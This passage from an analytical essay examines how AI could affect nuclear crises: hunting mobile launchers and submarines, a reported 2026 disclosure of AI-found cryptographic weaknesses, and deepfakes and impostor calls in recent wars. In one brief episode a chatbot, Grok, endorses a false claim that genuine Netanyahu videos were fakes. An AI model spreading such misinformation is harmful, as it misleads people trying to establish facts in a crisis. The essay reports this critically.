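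Players in any such game would still know that nobody would die. League and Dawson add that wargames encourage people to act more than real life does. If that tendency affects every group about equally, comparing the groups can still show how doubt affects decisions, but the share of teams that fire would not predict how often real leaders would fire.

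## What AI can reveal about an adversary, and whether the adversary can know

In the wargames, players learned from a briefing whether the enemy had a weapon to use against them, but Arden's president has only a report that Belmar may have located the launchers. How seriously to take such a report depends on what Belmar would have to do to get the information, which differs greatly between launchers, submarines, coded messages and computer networks.

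### Mobile launchers

To destroy a launcher on the road, Belmar has to find a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it, pass its position to a weapon and hit it before it drives away. American forces mostly failed at this in the 1991 Gulf War, even though they were fighting in open desert and controlled the air. Aircrews spotted an Iraqi missile launcher on 42 occasions, but they could pick it out well enough to release a weapon on only eight of them. The US Air Force's own survey of the war could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any launchers.

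Finding a vehicle depends mostly on sensors. Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but one in low orbit sees a given place for only a few minutes per pass. AI can help decide where to point satellites and can search their images far faster than human analysts, but it cannot add more satellites.

AI probably helps most with identifying launchers, which is hard because there are so many other vehicles. Suppose Belmar's sensors pick up Arden's 50 launchers among 100,000 other large vehicles. Software that recognizes 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else produces about 48 correct detections and 1,000 false ones, so only one in 22 flagged vehicles is a launcher. If better software cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, about five in six flagged vehicles are launchers.

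Belmar would need good examples to train such software. It may have thousands of pictures of Arden's launchers in garrison but very few of launchers under netting in a forest. Developers of missile-warning software face a more severe form of this problem, because they have no real attacks to train it on.

Tracking is harder to improve with software alone. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 10 km of its last known position after 15 minutes. AI can narrow the search by learning which roads and hiding places the crews prefer, but if Belmar loses track of a launcher even once, it has to start looking for it again. If Belmar has a 95% chance of finding the launcher again after each ten-minute gap in coverage, it has only a 16% chance of still following it after six hours. At 99% per gap, the chance is 70%.

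Software can also cut the time between sighting a launcher and ordering a strike. It does little to shorten the weapon's flight, which is when launchers could escape in RAND's model. A weapon that can receive an updated position in flight might still hit a launcher that has moved.

All five steps have to succeed, so improving only some of them helps less than one might expect. The table starts with an invented 90% chance of success at each step and raises some of those chances to 99%.

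| Steps raised to 99% | Chance of destroying a given launcher | Launchers expected to survive, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 20 or 21 |
| Finding and identifying | 71% | 14 |
| Everything except the strike | 86% | 7 |
| All five | 95% | 2 or 3 |

These figures treat the steps as independent and ignore anything Arden does in response. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could thwart a search for hidden missiles, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Geography also affects the search, since a small country with few paved roads is much easier to watch than Russia or China. Arden's president has good reason to believe that Belmar's AI has found some of the launchers, but much less to think Belmar could destroy nearly all of them tonight.

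### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and absorbs most light within a short distance, so anyone hunting a submarine relies mainly on sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from the submarine's machinery, while active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, which also alerts the crew that someone is looking for them. The quietest missile submarines are hard to distinguish from background noise except at close range.

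AI can help by picking a faint pattern out of that noise. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so hearing a submarine at twice the range means detecting a signal a quarter as strong. Doubling each sensor's range from 10 km to 20 km would cut the number needed to cover a patrol area of a million square kilometres from about 3,200 to about 800, ignoring overlap. Doubling the range of magnetic detectors requires about eight times the sensitivity, because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance.

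Power limits what even 800 sensors can do. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises with about the cube of its speed, so a drone that doubles its speed drains its battery eight times as fast and covers a quarter of the distance. Underwater gliders that last for months travel at about one knot. A nuclear submarine can exceed 20 knots, so a glider that detects one cannot follow it.

The drone also has to report what it heard. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so it must surface, use a cable or transmit by sound. Sound takes 20 seconds to travel 30 km and carries very little data over that distance. AI does help here, because software on board can analyse the recording and send a few words instead of hours of audio. Cables on the seabed carry far more data, but they stay in one place and an enemy can cut them.

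Better software therefore threatens submarines most in narrow waters they have to pass through and near the ports they leave from. The OpenAI scenario mentioned earlier, in which undersea sensing advances ten times faster, would produce much better sensors, but a navy would still have to build them in large numbers, power them and receive their data. A rival might notice some of that activity.

An adversary might also go years without realizing what has been revealed. From the 1950s the US Navy listened to Soviet submarines through arrays of microphones on the seabed, and Soviet crews went on patrol without knowing how often the Americans heard them. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to Moscow in the late 1960s. Historians often credit his material with alerting Soviet leaders to how easily the United States could track their submarines, and later Soviet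 submarines were much quieter. Soviet leaders could not have learned as much from what happened to the submarines at sea.

### The December 2026 disclosure

Codebreaking is even harder for the victim to notice. Belmar can record Arden's encrypted messages from a cable or satellite link and try to decrypt them at home, without changing anything in Arden's network.

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. The widely used RSA system, for instance, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its two prime factors. Anyone who finds a much faster way to do this may be able to read other people's messages, and perhaps forge the digital signatures that prove who sent them. Governments were already planning to replace these systems with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, because future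 quantum computers should be able to solve the older problems.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

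In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) reports that the NSA wanted the two companies to leave any further cryptography research to a small team in close contact with the agency.

On 2 December the NSA publicly warned that recent discoveries by leading AI companies, together with the existing risk from quantum computers, posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It urged the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not establish how the two statements fitted together, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026). Neither statement identified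 the companies or the systems affected.

Speculation began immediately. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on 3 December that people should assume that every system using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, might be affected. Asked whether anyone had broken RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA, Prince replied that there were worse things, then later deleted the reply, according to 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI、Anthropic再联发声明* (2026). According to Faisal's summary of the press reports, RSA-2048 has not been broken. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

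Anthropic and OpenAI then issued a joint statement on 5 December. In the version OpenAI published, the companies confirm that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had expected to replace their own systems several years from then, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They added that "American labs are not the only research labs".

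The news agency AFP read the statement as a sign that both companies were still testing their models on encryption, even though the NSA had reportedly asked them to stop (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)).

### What other governments were left to guess

A foreign government that read all this learned that the weaknesses were real, but not which of its own systems they affected, how much computing an attack would take, or when the models had found them. It also could not tell whether the NSA already had the same methods or had begun using the companies' findings against foreign traffic. There is no public evidence that the NSA had begun doing so, but that would hardly reassure a foreign intelligence chief, since there would be none even if it had.

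Old messages are also at risk. In its advice of 2 December, the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and other states have to assume that the United States does the same. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca described the risk with three numbers. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, an adversary will be able to read some messages that should still be secret. If Arden's war plans must stay secret for ten years, the replacement takes three and the break comes in five, Belmar will be able to read the last of the old messages eight years too early. After the December disclosure, Arden would have to consider that *z* might be zero. New encryption would then protect new messages, but not those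 Belmar had already recorded.

The disclosure is less alarming for nuclear launch orders. It concerned cryptography that protects the internet, whereas militaries send many of their most important orders with classified algorithms and secret keys that they deliver by hand. A weakness in internet cryptography need not affect those systems. But launchers need fuel, food, spare parts and railway wagons, and suppliers and railways use ordinary commercial encryption. Belmar could learn a good deal about where the launchers are from the suppliers' and railways' messages alone.

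Early reactions in China and Russia came from experts and state-run media, not from governments. In Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security*, Chen Libo, an engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, saw "some cracks in the wall" but did not expect the wall to break soon. The article presented access to AI models as the larger problem. American companies restrict the use of their best models in China, and users who ask about security can face identity checks or a suspended account, so foreigners in effect decide when China can find its own security flaws. The article argued that China needs its own top-tier models.

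The Russian analyst Eldar Murtazin was more suspicious. He thought it unlikely that AI could break the encryption, and suggested that US agencies were using the scare to push new standards that might contain backdoors (Миронов, 2026, *Новые стандарты безопасности в США пытаются внедрить под предлогом защиты от ИИ*, published on a state broadcaster's site). The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина notes in *ИИ-компании обнаружили уязвимости в шифровании данных* that leaks in 2013 about a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and about the NSA's influence over encryption standards, had already left the industry with a lasting distrust of the agency.

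The warning can raise both fears, of being scooped and of being duped. A government that believes it should replace its encryption quickly, but the warning and much of the advice come from the agency most interested in reading that government's messages. Distrusting the advice and doing nothing may leave those messages exposed, while following it means either trusting standards that a rival endorsed or spending years developing its own. There is no sign in the reactions that anyone raised a military alert, but the statement was only a day or two old, and no crisis was under way between the powers most concerned.

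The same distrust affects forecasts of what China might do. A month earlier, Britain's cyber agency had said China was highly likely to frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as speculation and a smear, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026).

### Intruders in the network

Belmar can read Arden's encrypted messages without breaking the encryption if it can get into the computers where people read them. AI is making this easier. In the same Global Times article, Chen calls finding software flaws "a fairly ordinary skill" for anyone with a leading model. The article adds that autonomous AI agents can now probe a network, adapt and try again without tiring, and that an intruder needs only one opening in everything the defender has to protect. A guarded military network would still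 be a harder target than an ordinary company's.

Breaking into a network leaves traces that codebreaking does not, but the victim may take years to find them. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* recounts that a Chinese operation known as Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Even after finding an intrusion in the railway network, Arden's technicians may not know what the intruder copied, or whether the purpose was to count launchers or to stop the trains on the first day of a war.

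An undiscovered intrusion has the opposite effect on the victim. If Arden doesn't know that Belmar is in its networks, it doesn't fear being scooped and might make demands it cannot back up. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised it, and that both sides might then go to war expecting to win, which is the misplaced certainty of the restraint view.

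### Why estimates go wrong

Nobody can count AI capabilities the way Schelling counted missiles, and Rendall and colleagues add that the tests developers use to measure them are imprecise and often misleading. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or searching for missile launchers.

Estimates also go out of date quickly. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, predicted that the most advanced AI systems would exceed the industry's expectations (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)). CyberScoop reported that the agencies gave the timeline as "not years, it is months" and expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, even if companies tried to restrict them.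 A file that Arden's spies compiled on Belmar's software last winter may describe a system Belmar no longer uses.

Public models are also a poor guide to what a rival has. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A foreign analyst who tests only public models will therefore underestimate the rival's capabilities by an unknown amount. An analyst who knows this may overcorrect and assume the rival can do almost anything.

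The essay on the AI arms race points out that secrecy also keeps analysts from knowing everything their own side knows, or from reliably judging classified claims about it. Belmar's diplomats might tell Arden in good faith that Belmar isn't tracking Arden's launchers, because the office that tracks them has never told the diplomats. Arden could correctly judge the diplomats to be honest and wrongly conclude that its launchers aren't being tracked.

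### Conceal or reveal

Suppose Belmar really has found the launchers. It can tell Arden and demand concessions, or say nothing and keep the advantage for a war. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long examine this choice for military capabilities that work best when the enemy does not know about them. They argue that it depends on how unique the capability is and how the rival is likely to respond. A state with several ways of achieving the same thing loses less by revealing one of them. It should also be more willing to reveal a capability that the rival can do little to counter.

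In the 1980s, the United States disclosed some of its plans against Soviet forces and hid others. The US Navy published a strategy in 1986 that openly threatened Soviet missile submarines, which Moscow could not quickly replace or make quieter. The United States kept secret a programme called Canopy Wing for disrupting Soviet military communications, because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited once it knew of them. But an American soldier sold documents about the programme to East German intelligence.

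A small calculation shows how the choice might change during a crisis. Suppose Arden would make concessions worth 30 to Belmar if it believed it was exposed, and a demonstration has a 70% chance of convincing it. Showing the capability then brings Belmar an expected gain of 21. If the capability is worth 100 to Belmar in a war, the expected loss from showing it is 100 times the chance of war times the share of the capability that Belmar loses once Arden responds. Arden can move launchers within hours and switch its most important messages to another channel, but it needs years to build quieter submarines.

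| What Belmar shows | Share of the capability lost | Expected cost if war is 10% likely | Expected cost if war is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can track Arden's submarines | 20% | 2 | 10 |
| It can track Arden's launchers | 80% | 8 | 40 |
| It can read Arden's codes | 100% | 10 | 50 |

Belmar gains by revealing any of the three capabilities when war is unlikely, but only by revealing that it can track submarines when war is as likely as not. On these numbers, Belmar reveals less about launchers and codes as the crisis gets worse, which is when Arden most needs to know. This pattern would be weaker if Belmar expected larger concessions as war approached, and stronger if Belmar feared that a frightened Arden might fire, as the first of the three views predicts.

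Arden learns little from Belmar's silence. If Arden puts the chance that Belmar has found its launchers at 50%, and Belmar would keep quiet 80% of the time if it had found them and 95% of the time if it had not, the silence lowers Arden's estimate only to 46%. A boast without proof is not much more informative, for the reasons Fearon gave.

Using secret knowledge can also reveal it. In the Second World War, Britain sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy it had already located from decoded messages, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft for the attack. Britain kept the codebreaking secret until the 1970s. Belmar would similarly have to limit its use of what it learned from AI, which would make the knowledge less useful before a war. Rendall and colleagues also report an argument that espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived. If Arden has a spy in Belmar's software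 laboratory, Arden may learn how exposed it is and how to hide.

The American disclosure in December revealed that cryptographic weaknesses exist but did not name the affected algorithms. Keeping the weaknesses entirely secret would have left American systems open to anyone who found them independently, because the United States and its companies rely on much the same cryptography as everyone else. The companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Naming the algorithms would have helped defenders decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown other laboratories where to look. Even without the names, a rival's researchers can learn from the disclosure that a search is worthwhile.

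Arden's one way to find out more for itself is to send a false order over a channel it suspects Belmar is reading. The order would direct launchers to a place where none will go, and Arden would watch whether Belmar's satellites and missiles turn towards that place. A clear reaction would be strong evidence that Belmar is reading the channel. But Belmar's officers may recognise the trick and ignore the order. If they believe it, they may take an instruction to move nuclear missiles during a crisis as preparation for an attack.

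## Whether fakes have reached and moved decision-makers

Arden would write its false order for the few officers in Belmar who might be listening, but most people who made fakes during the wars of 2025 and 2026 wanted as large an audience as possible. A fake can spread widely without convincing any official, and an official who believes it may still give the same orders.

In Arden's case, we would want to know how many people have seen the video, whether the president thinks it is genuine, and whether the president gives an order they would not otherwise have given. View counts help only with the first question. For the second, we usually need an official to repeat a fake in public or admit a mistake. Most evidence on the third remains classified.

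### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought from 7 to 10 May 2025. Early in the fighting, a deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. The forger seems to have mixed real footage of a news conference with invented remarks, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* reports that Indian accounts spread the video and that it reached prime-time television debates before anyone exposed it. Some news outlets ran reports based on it and then deleted them, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*.

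Pakistani accounts and media spread falsehoods too, often without AI. Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025) finds that a video said to show the destruction of an Indian airbase came from the war in Sudan. It also describes an invented report by Pakistan's state news agency that India had fired six ballistic missiles, five of which landed in the Indian city of Amritsar.

People who share such material do not necessarily believe it. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) reproduces a post from an Indian account urging followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false".

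On 15 May, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, repeated a fake in the Senate, saying that the British newspaper *The Daily Telegraph* had called Pakistan's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". The newspaper had not published such an article. The page in circulation was apparently AI-made, with misspellings such as "Aur Force", as Geo Fact Check's *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* points out. Dar may have believed the fake or simply liked it. Neither he nor whoever prepared the speech kept it out, probably because it was what they wanted to hear. The fighting had already stopped, so the mistake could not have affected it.

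There is no public evidence that either government attacked, held back or changed its alert level because of a fake. The fake most like Arden's video was the forged audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, but India made no known military response to it.

Timing may have limited the effect of one fake. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) examines a clip in which Trump appeared to accuse India of breaking the ceasefire with a drone attack on civilians. The clip had more than 344,000 views on Facebook by 27 May, over two weeks after the ceasefire. Pakistani officials might have found the accusation harder to ignore in the first hours of a shaky truce.

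### The burning aircraft carrier

The American and Israeli war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 produced far more AI-made material. In the war's first two weeks, the *New York Times* identified over 110 distinct AI-generated images and videos about it (Thompson, 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*). They showed explosions that never happened, ruins on streets that nobody had attacked and protests by soldiers who did not exist. The count covers only fakes that the newspaper found, so it is a minimum.

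Most of the fakes served Iranian propaganda, according to the analytics firm Cyabra, cited in The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. German outlets including *Der Spiegel* published AI-made images they had received through a network of agencies.

Israel also used synthetic media. Netanyahu's official account posted a 72-second video in which he seemed to speak Farsi and called on Iranians to take to the streets. The footage was real but the voice was AI-generated, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. Iran and the United States both published AI-made memes, many of them too obviously fake to fool anyone, as Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* explains. Other people posted fakes to make money. X pays some users based on how many people see their posts, which rewards sensational fakes, as Brookings'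 *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes.

The best-known false claim about the fighting came from Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who said they had hit the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with ballistic missiles. On 1 March, US Central Command (CENTCOM) called this a lie and said the missiles "didn't even come close", in a statement quoted in Lead Stories' *Video Does Not Show US Aircraft Carrier Lincoln Burning* (2026). It then released footage of the carrier conducting flight operations on 3 March, which appears on its *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) page.

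The videos offered as proof came from varied sources. Lead Stories suggests that one may have come from Arma 3, a military video game. Thai PBS's *Claim of Iran sinking US aircraft carrier found to be US warship* traces another to a 2020 fire aboard a different American ship. NewsMeter's *Iran attacks US aircraft carrier?* found that an AI-made clip had been online since August 2025, six months before the war.

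Another AI video showed a second carrier, the USS Gerald R. Ford, on fire. SeeCheck's *Video Allegedly Showing Fire on a U.S. Aircraft Carrier* explains that the Ford did catch fire on 12 March, but the fire was in its laundry and was not caused by combat. Anyone trying to confirm the video could therefore have found genuine reports of a fire on the ship. Payne's (2026) fact-check, *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack*, found that in September people were still presenting an AI-made carrier video from March as new.

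None of this fooled the American leadership, and the US Navy could check with the Lincoln's crew whether the ship was burning. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth both publicly called the carrier footage fake, and on 16 March Trump complained that Iran was using "disinformation plus AI", according to PolitiFact.

Iranian commanders had no such way to check. If they believed their missiles had hit, they might have overrated their weapons and taken greater risks, or decided they had retaliated enough. No public evidence shows what they believed. Outsiders had trouble checking too, because the satellite company Planet Labs had started holding back images of the region for two weeks instead of four days, The Decoder reports.

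### Proving that Netanyahu was alive

In March 2026 many people refused to believe genuine videos of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traces the episode to 9 March, when social media users claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother. A rumour about an attack on Netanyahu's home seems to have started with Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Tasnim cited remarks that a former UN weapons inspector had made on RT, a Russian-backed channel.

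Unrelated events then seemed to fit the story. Two American envoys cancelled a trip to Israel, and on 11 March Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting. An AI-made video circulated the same day, showing a man who looked like him lying on rubble. On 12 March someone interrupted a television interview with the US Treasury secretary because the president wanted to see him. A post sharing the interview with the words "Netanyahu is dead" drew 8.3 million views.

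Netanyahu gave a press briefing by video on 12 March, his first since the war began. In a blurry still from it, the bulge of his palm looked like a sixth finger. AI image generators have often produced hands with too many fingers, so people concluded that the briefing was a deepfake and that Netanyahu must be dead.

Fact-checkers quickly showed that Netanyahu had five fingers on each hand. But on 13 March Grok, the chatbot built into X, endorsed the claim that he had an extra finger and described it as a classic sign of AI (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*). The same day, a forged screenshot circulated that appeared to show his office saying it was trying to contact him.

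On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, joking about the rumours and holding up both hands. Viewers objected that his coffee did not spill when it should have and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok called this video a deepfake too, in a reply quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?*. But when another user asked that day about the sixth finger, Grok answered that it was probably an optical illusion, according to Northeast Herald's *Benjamin Netanyahu fine, his office says*.

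Netanyahu tried again on 16 March with a video of himself talking to people outdoors. This time viewers noticed that his ring seemed to disappear in some frames, and X users added a warning under the post. On 17 March he posted a video with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said that Trump had sent him to make sure the prime minister was all right.

Three teams working with the human rights group WITNESS examined the café video, found no significant evidence of AI manipulation and judged it very likely authentic, Chowdhury writes. They attributed the oddities to causes such as a phone's portrait mode and the contrast between a cup and a jacket. The detection company GetReal Security found no signs of AI either. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results but established that the date on the screen was in 2026, according to Tuquero. The café had also posted its own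 pictures of the visit.

More checking can make a genuine video look more suspicious. If 20 detection tools each wrongly flag 5% of genuine videos, and their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will flag a given genuine video. Thousands of viewers searching frame by frame for glitches are almost certain to find some, and each new video gives them more frames to search. A single anomaly is therefore very weak evidence of a fake unless we know how many people were searching.

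The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That count shows how far the rumour spread, but it includes people mocking or denying it. On 15 March Iran's state news agency reported that the Revolutionary Guards had vowed to kill Netanyahu if he was still alive. The Guards may have been unsure whether he was, or they may have been encouraging the rumour. They promised to go after him either way, so the doubt had no visible effect on their plans.

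Washington could send an ambassador to see Netanyahu, but Iran could not. In a crisis, the rival usually needs proof the most and has the least access to it. If Arden believed that Belmar's president was dead and dismissed a genuine address as a deepfake, it might ignore a peace offer in that address.

### Who gains from doubt

Netanyahu posted genuine evidence that he was alive, but people dismissed it as fake, so the liar's dividend worked against him. Anyone who wanted to believe that Iran had killed him could go on believing it, whatever he posted. EDMO's *The First AI War* describes the same thing in the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, when people dismissed authentic photographs as fake, including one of a corpse in the rubble in Tehran.

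The best evidence on how such dismissals work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), published in the *American Political Science Review*, which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of one of four real political scandals, in text or on video. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. In some versions, the politician stressed that nobody could know what was true any more, and in others they blamed opponents to rally supporters.

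Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did when the scandal was in text. They mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents worked in one of the two studies that used it. Schiff and colleagues note in a summary of their work that, in another of the experiments, fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

The result for video is reassuring but may be out of date. Schiff and colleagues published the study in February 2024, before anyone with a phone could make a realistic video in minutes. In the Netanyahu episode, people dismissed one video after another. The study's participants were also voters judging politicians, whereas intelligence officers can examine the original file and ask where it came from.

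The result for text may matter more in a crisis, because governments that accuse a rival often publish a written summary of their intelligence rather than the original recordings or images, which would reveal how they got them. Belmar would find such a summary easier to dismiss than footage of its launchers. The study also found that denials did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so they may work partly by giving supporters an excuse. A hesitant ally of Arden's might likewise welcome Belmar's denial as an excuse to stay out of the dispute.

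Doubt about a genuine video has contributed to military action at least once. In Gabon, a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped spur a failed coup, according to Schiff and colleagues.

### Impostors in diplomatic contacts

Most of the wartime fakes were public posts, but AI impersonation comes closer to the channels leaders use with each other. In June 2025 someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal. The impostor left at least two of them voicemails, probably to get information or access to accounts, according to a diplomatic cable described in KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. One American official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025,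 *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*).

A year later, an impostor posing as Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's national security council, fooled Greece's national security adviser, Thanos Dokos, on a live video call. "I thought I was talking to Umerov," Dokos said afterwards, as quoted in To Vima's *Russian Pranksters Mock Athens Over Dokos Hoax Call*. The callers were Vovan and Lexus, two Russian pranksters. Critics have long accused them of links to Russian intelligence, which the pair deny.

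The Greek government blamed the hoax on highly advanced AI. Vovan mocked this and said the pair had simply emailed Dokos's office from a Gmail account. Both accounts could be true, since the pair could have secured the meeting by email and then used a deepfake during it. Karatrantos argues in *Tabula rasa* (2026) that such hoaxes depend less on a perfect deepfake than on social engineering, which means manipulating people into trusting a stranger. Walker warned in *Playing Telephone* (2022) that leaders probably overestimate how well they know each other and may not notice a slightly different voice.

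The security adviser to Lithuania's president also confirmed that he had spoken to an Umerov impostor whose voice was probably AI-generated, according to Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters*. The adviser already knew the real Umerov's voice, and his Estonian counterpart received a similar call, according to RazomUA's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It*.

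The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a scam in which the victim joined a video conference that criminals had staged with deepfakes of Singapore's prime minister and other officials.

At least two of these advisers believed the deception, but there is no sign that it changed a military decision. The callers mainly wanted embarrassing footage, but they also collected information. Dokos told the false Umerov that Greece would react very strongly to another accident like the recent discovery of a Ukrainian drone off a Greek island, and that an election was coming. The Greek and Lithuanian officials said nobody had disclosed secrets. Still, being duped can also lead to being scooped, because a rival who knew how strongly Greece would react, and why, would have information useful in a crisis.

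All the impostors posed as friends, which makes sense because people are less guarded with friends. A forger who wanted to provoke Arden would therefore probably do better to pose as an ally with urgent news of an attack than as Belmar's president. Vovan and Lexus tried something similar when they told the exiled Iranian opposition figure Reza Pahlavi that Germany was ready to join a strike on Iran, according to Res Publica.

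### Experiments with deepfakes

The NATO planning exercise mentioned earlier is the only one of these cases in which a fake led to a military order. The fake was a news video, and the order was part of a game. Rauschenbach describes the exercise in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*. Allied Command Transformation and NATO's communications and information agency ran it. The planners had reliable analytical tools and detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, but they also faced deepfakes, time pressure, and misleading AI tools made by Reality Defender, Rauschenbach's company.

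Rauschenbach doesn't say how many people took part or mention a comparison group, so we can't tell how many planners favoured the attack or whether they would have ordered it without the video. Even if the false story caused the order, a written version might have worked just as well. NATO appears not to have published its own account, and Biometric Update's February 2026 coverage of the exercise relied on the company's post. The exercise shows that the mistake is possible, but not how likely it is.

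Research on the public suggests the video format may not have been decisive. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested deepfakes of politicians on 5,750 Americans. Up to half the participants found the deepfakes credible, but they found the same falsehoods about as credible in text headlines or audio. When participants had to tell real videos from deepfakes, supporters of different parties were similarly good at identifying the deepfakes but differed in how well they recognised the real videos. That fits the Netanyahu episode, in which people rejected genuine footage that contradicted what they already believed.

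The carrier videos support the same conclusion, because old footage of a ship fire worked as well as anything AI could make. AI may contribute mainly by letting more people make more fakes, on any subject, within minutes of an event. But Barari and colleagues began this work before the current video generators existed. A live call with a familiar face is also very different from a short clip, and Dokos might not have believed a false headline about Umerov.

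### No known strike

There is no public evidence that an AI-made fake caused a strike in either war. In the closest real case reported so far, Americans nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error, not a deliberate fake. With so many fakes in circulation and so many people watching, this record counts against the idea that any convincing video can push a government into war.

This record is much weaker evidence about a nuclear crisis, because two wars are a very small sample. If fakes had a one-in-three chance of causing a strike in each war, both would pass without one 44% of the time. Even ten crises without such a strike would not rule out a one-in-ten risk per crisis, because at that risk all ten would pass without one about 35% of the time. The 110 fakes of the Iran war do not make the sample much larger, since they appeared in the same war and the same few governments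 dismissed them.

Those governments could also check most of the claims. The US Navy knew where its carrier was, Pakistan knew whether its spokesman had admitted to losing jets, and Israel knew that its prime minister was alive. Arden, by contrast, cannot check whether a commander in Belmar has ordered a launch. Both wars were under way before most of the fakes appeared, so leaders had decided to fight for other reasons. None of those leaders is known to have had only minutes to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing them.

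The record also leaves out fakes that never became public. Fact-checkers study what people post, and Vovan and Lexus publish their calls. Someone who wanted to start a war would have good reason to send a forged launch order to only one president, and a government that had acted on the order would probably want to keep that quiet.

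## When the fear has driven real crises

The evidence of how an alarming report can start a confrontation is better for older crises than for the wars of 2025 and 2026, because archives have opened and some participants have explained their actions. In May 1967, Egypt received a false report about Israeli troops three weeks before war broke out. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer to help search for signs of an American nuclear attack. In October 2022, Russia announced that Ukraine was about to set off a radioactive bomb.

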